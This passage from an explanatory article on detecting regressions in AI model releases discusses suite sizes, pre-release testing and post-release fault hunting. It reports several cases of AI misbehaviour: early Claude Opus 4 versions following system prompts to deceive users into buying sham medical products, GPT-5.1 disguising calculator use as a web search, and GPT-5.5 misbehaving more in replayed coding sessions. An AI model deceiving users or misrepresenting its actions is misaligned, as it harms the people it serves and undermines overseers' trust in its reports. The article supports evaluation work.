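
The team needs roughly 1,800 items, with one answer per item from each release, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 200 items, the chance is about 15%. A "no regression" result from a suite that small would be consistent with a drop of several points.

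Anthropic didn't publish the size of its suites or specify whether the 3% was a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. A relative fall of 3% from 70% would be 2.1 points, and detecting it would take about 3,700 items. The original suite may therefore have been too small, or it may have lacked the kinds of task that models do worse on when they have to be brief.

A fault that affects a small share of traffic can be hard to detect in the overall average, just as a decline in one topic can. Suppose the wrong servers had lowered the pass rate from 70% to 60%. A team that ran the same items on both kinds of server would need about 165 items to detect the difference. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.08 points, and detecting that would take about 2.6 million items. If 16% did, it would take about 6,400 items.

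Faults can also overlap. When three problems start and end on different dates and affect different users, no single release date separates the good answers from the bad ones. The shop could have this problem if it changed its refund instructions one week and its billing software the next. It should record which version produced each reply so it can compare the affected replies with the rest.

### Problems found before release

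The clearest published success comes from the development of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's system card for the model, a public report on its testing, describes an evaluation in which the system prompt instructed Claude to deceive users. In a typical case, Claude was supposed to run a medical advice app and help sell sham products. Early versions complied in almost every case, far more often than previous Claude models had.

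While investigating, the team discovered it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic doesn't think this was the sole cause, and fixing the behaviour took several changes to training. The final model returned to the much lower rate of its predecessors. The evaluation caught the problem because it measured the right behaviour, the effect was very large, and scores from earlier models provided a baseline.

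A team can also break its product on purpose to test whether its evaluation detects the damage. Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, removed the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model had written between its actions. The model's performance on Cursor's own suite fell by 30%, so the company added alerts to make sure its software always passed the reasoning along. Anthropic's idle-session bug caused the same kind of loss a few months later.

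But the effect depends on the model and the tasks. Cursor notes that OpenAI found only a 3% loss on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, when it removed the reasoning from GPT-5. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many items. The shop could run a similar experiment by deleting the policy text from its assistant's prompt. If the factuality score hardly changed, the team would know that its suite or its judge was too weak.

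OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct way to address unrepresentative tests. The method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then estimate how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, with identifying details removed.

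The researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made predictions for the other models retrospectively. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction might be 15 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviours whose rates changed substantially, the method predicted the direction and the new rate better than OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts did.

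The same method would have revealed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. The model did arithmetic with its browser tool but made it look like a web search. The researchers established this after the fact, so the finding shows that the method could have caught the problem, not that it stopped a release. OpenAI found no other new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

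Before deploying GPT-5.5 internally, OpenAI tested it by replaying 120,000 employee coding-agent sessions from GPT-5.4, using another model to imitate the tools. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI still released it to users.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The method can also give wrong results if people use the new model differently from the old one. Because it simulates only one answer at a time, it might miss an idle-session bug that made an assistant forget its reasoning over many turns.

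The food delivery company DoorDash provides an example close to the shop's situation. InfoQ's *DoorDash Builds LLM Conversation Simulator to Test Customer Support Chatbots at Scale* (2026) reports that its engineers can run hundreds of simulated customer conversations within minutes. By repeatedly revising its support chatbot against these tests, DoorDash reduced hallucinations in the simulations by 90%, and it says the result carried over into production. Repeated tuning can overfit a simulator as easily as a fixed set of questions, so the production result matters. This is evidence that offline scores can guide improvements, though DoorDash doesn't present it as a case of a test blocking a regression.

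### Faults located after release

Evaluations can still help after users complain. In autumn 2025, users reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was getting worse, although the main product metrics showed no immediate sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team investigated one hypothesis at a time.

Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team removed. Other evaluations confirmed that Codex got worse each time it replaced a long conversation with a summary. The team found no evidence that two months of prompt changes or the web search feature had caused a regression. It did find a subtle bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose. The team later confirmed that this bug had made the model switch languages mid-sentence, as users had reported, and estimated that it affected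 less than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo reports no single large cause. During the investigation, all OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used, and Anthropic later decided to have more of its staff do much the same.

Live measurements can narrow the search sooner. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor tracks the share of its agent's code that users keep and uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. Cursor also sets separate error baselines for each tool and model, because models make mistakes at different rates, and triggers an alert when errors rise well above the baseline. These measurements can catch a fault that the offline suite doesn't cover, but only after some customers have encountered it.

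Release evaluations sometimes miss changes that a simple word count would reveal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of putting goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit didn't show up as a falling evaluation score. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a researcher suggested checking for creature words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch.

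The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 made it worse. OpenAI then found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as other traffic. The reward signal for that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the team examined, and these words had also spread to answers without the personality.

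OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex telling it not to mention goblins.
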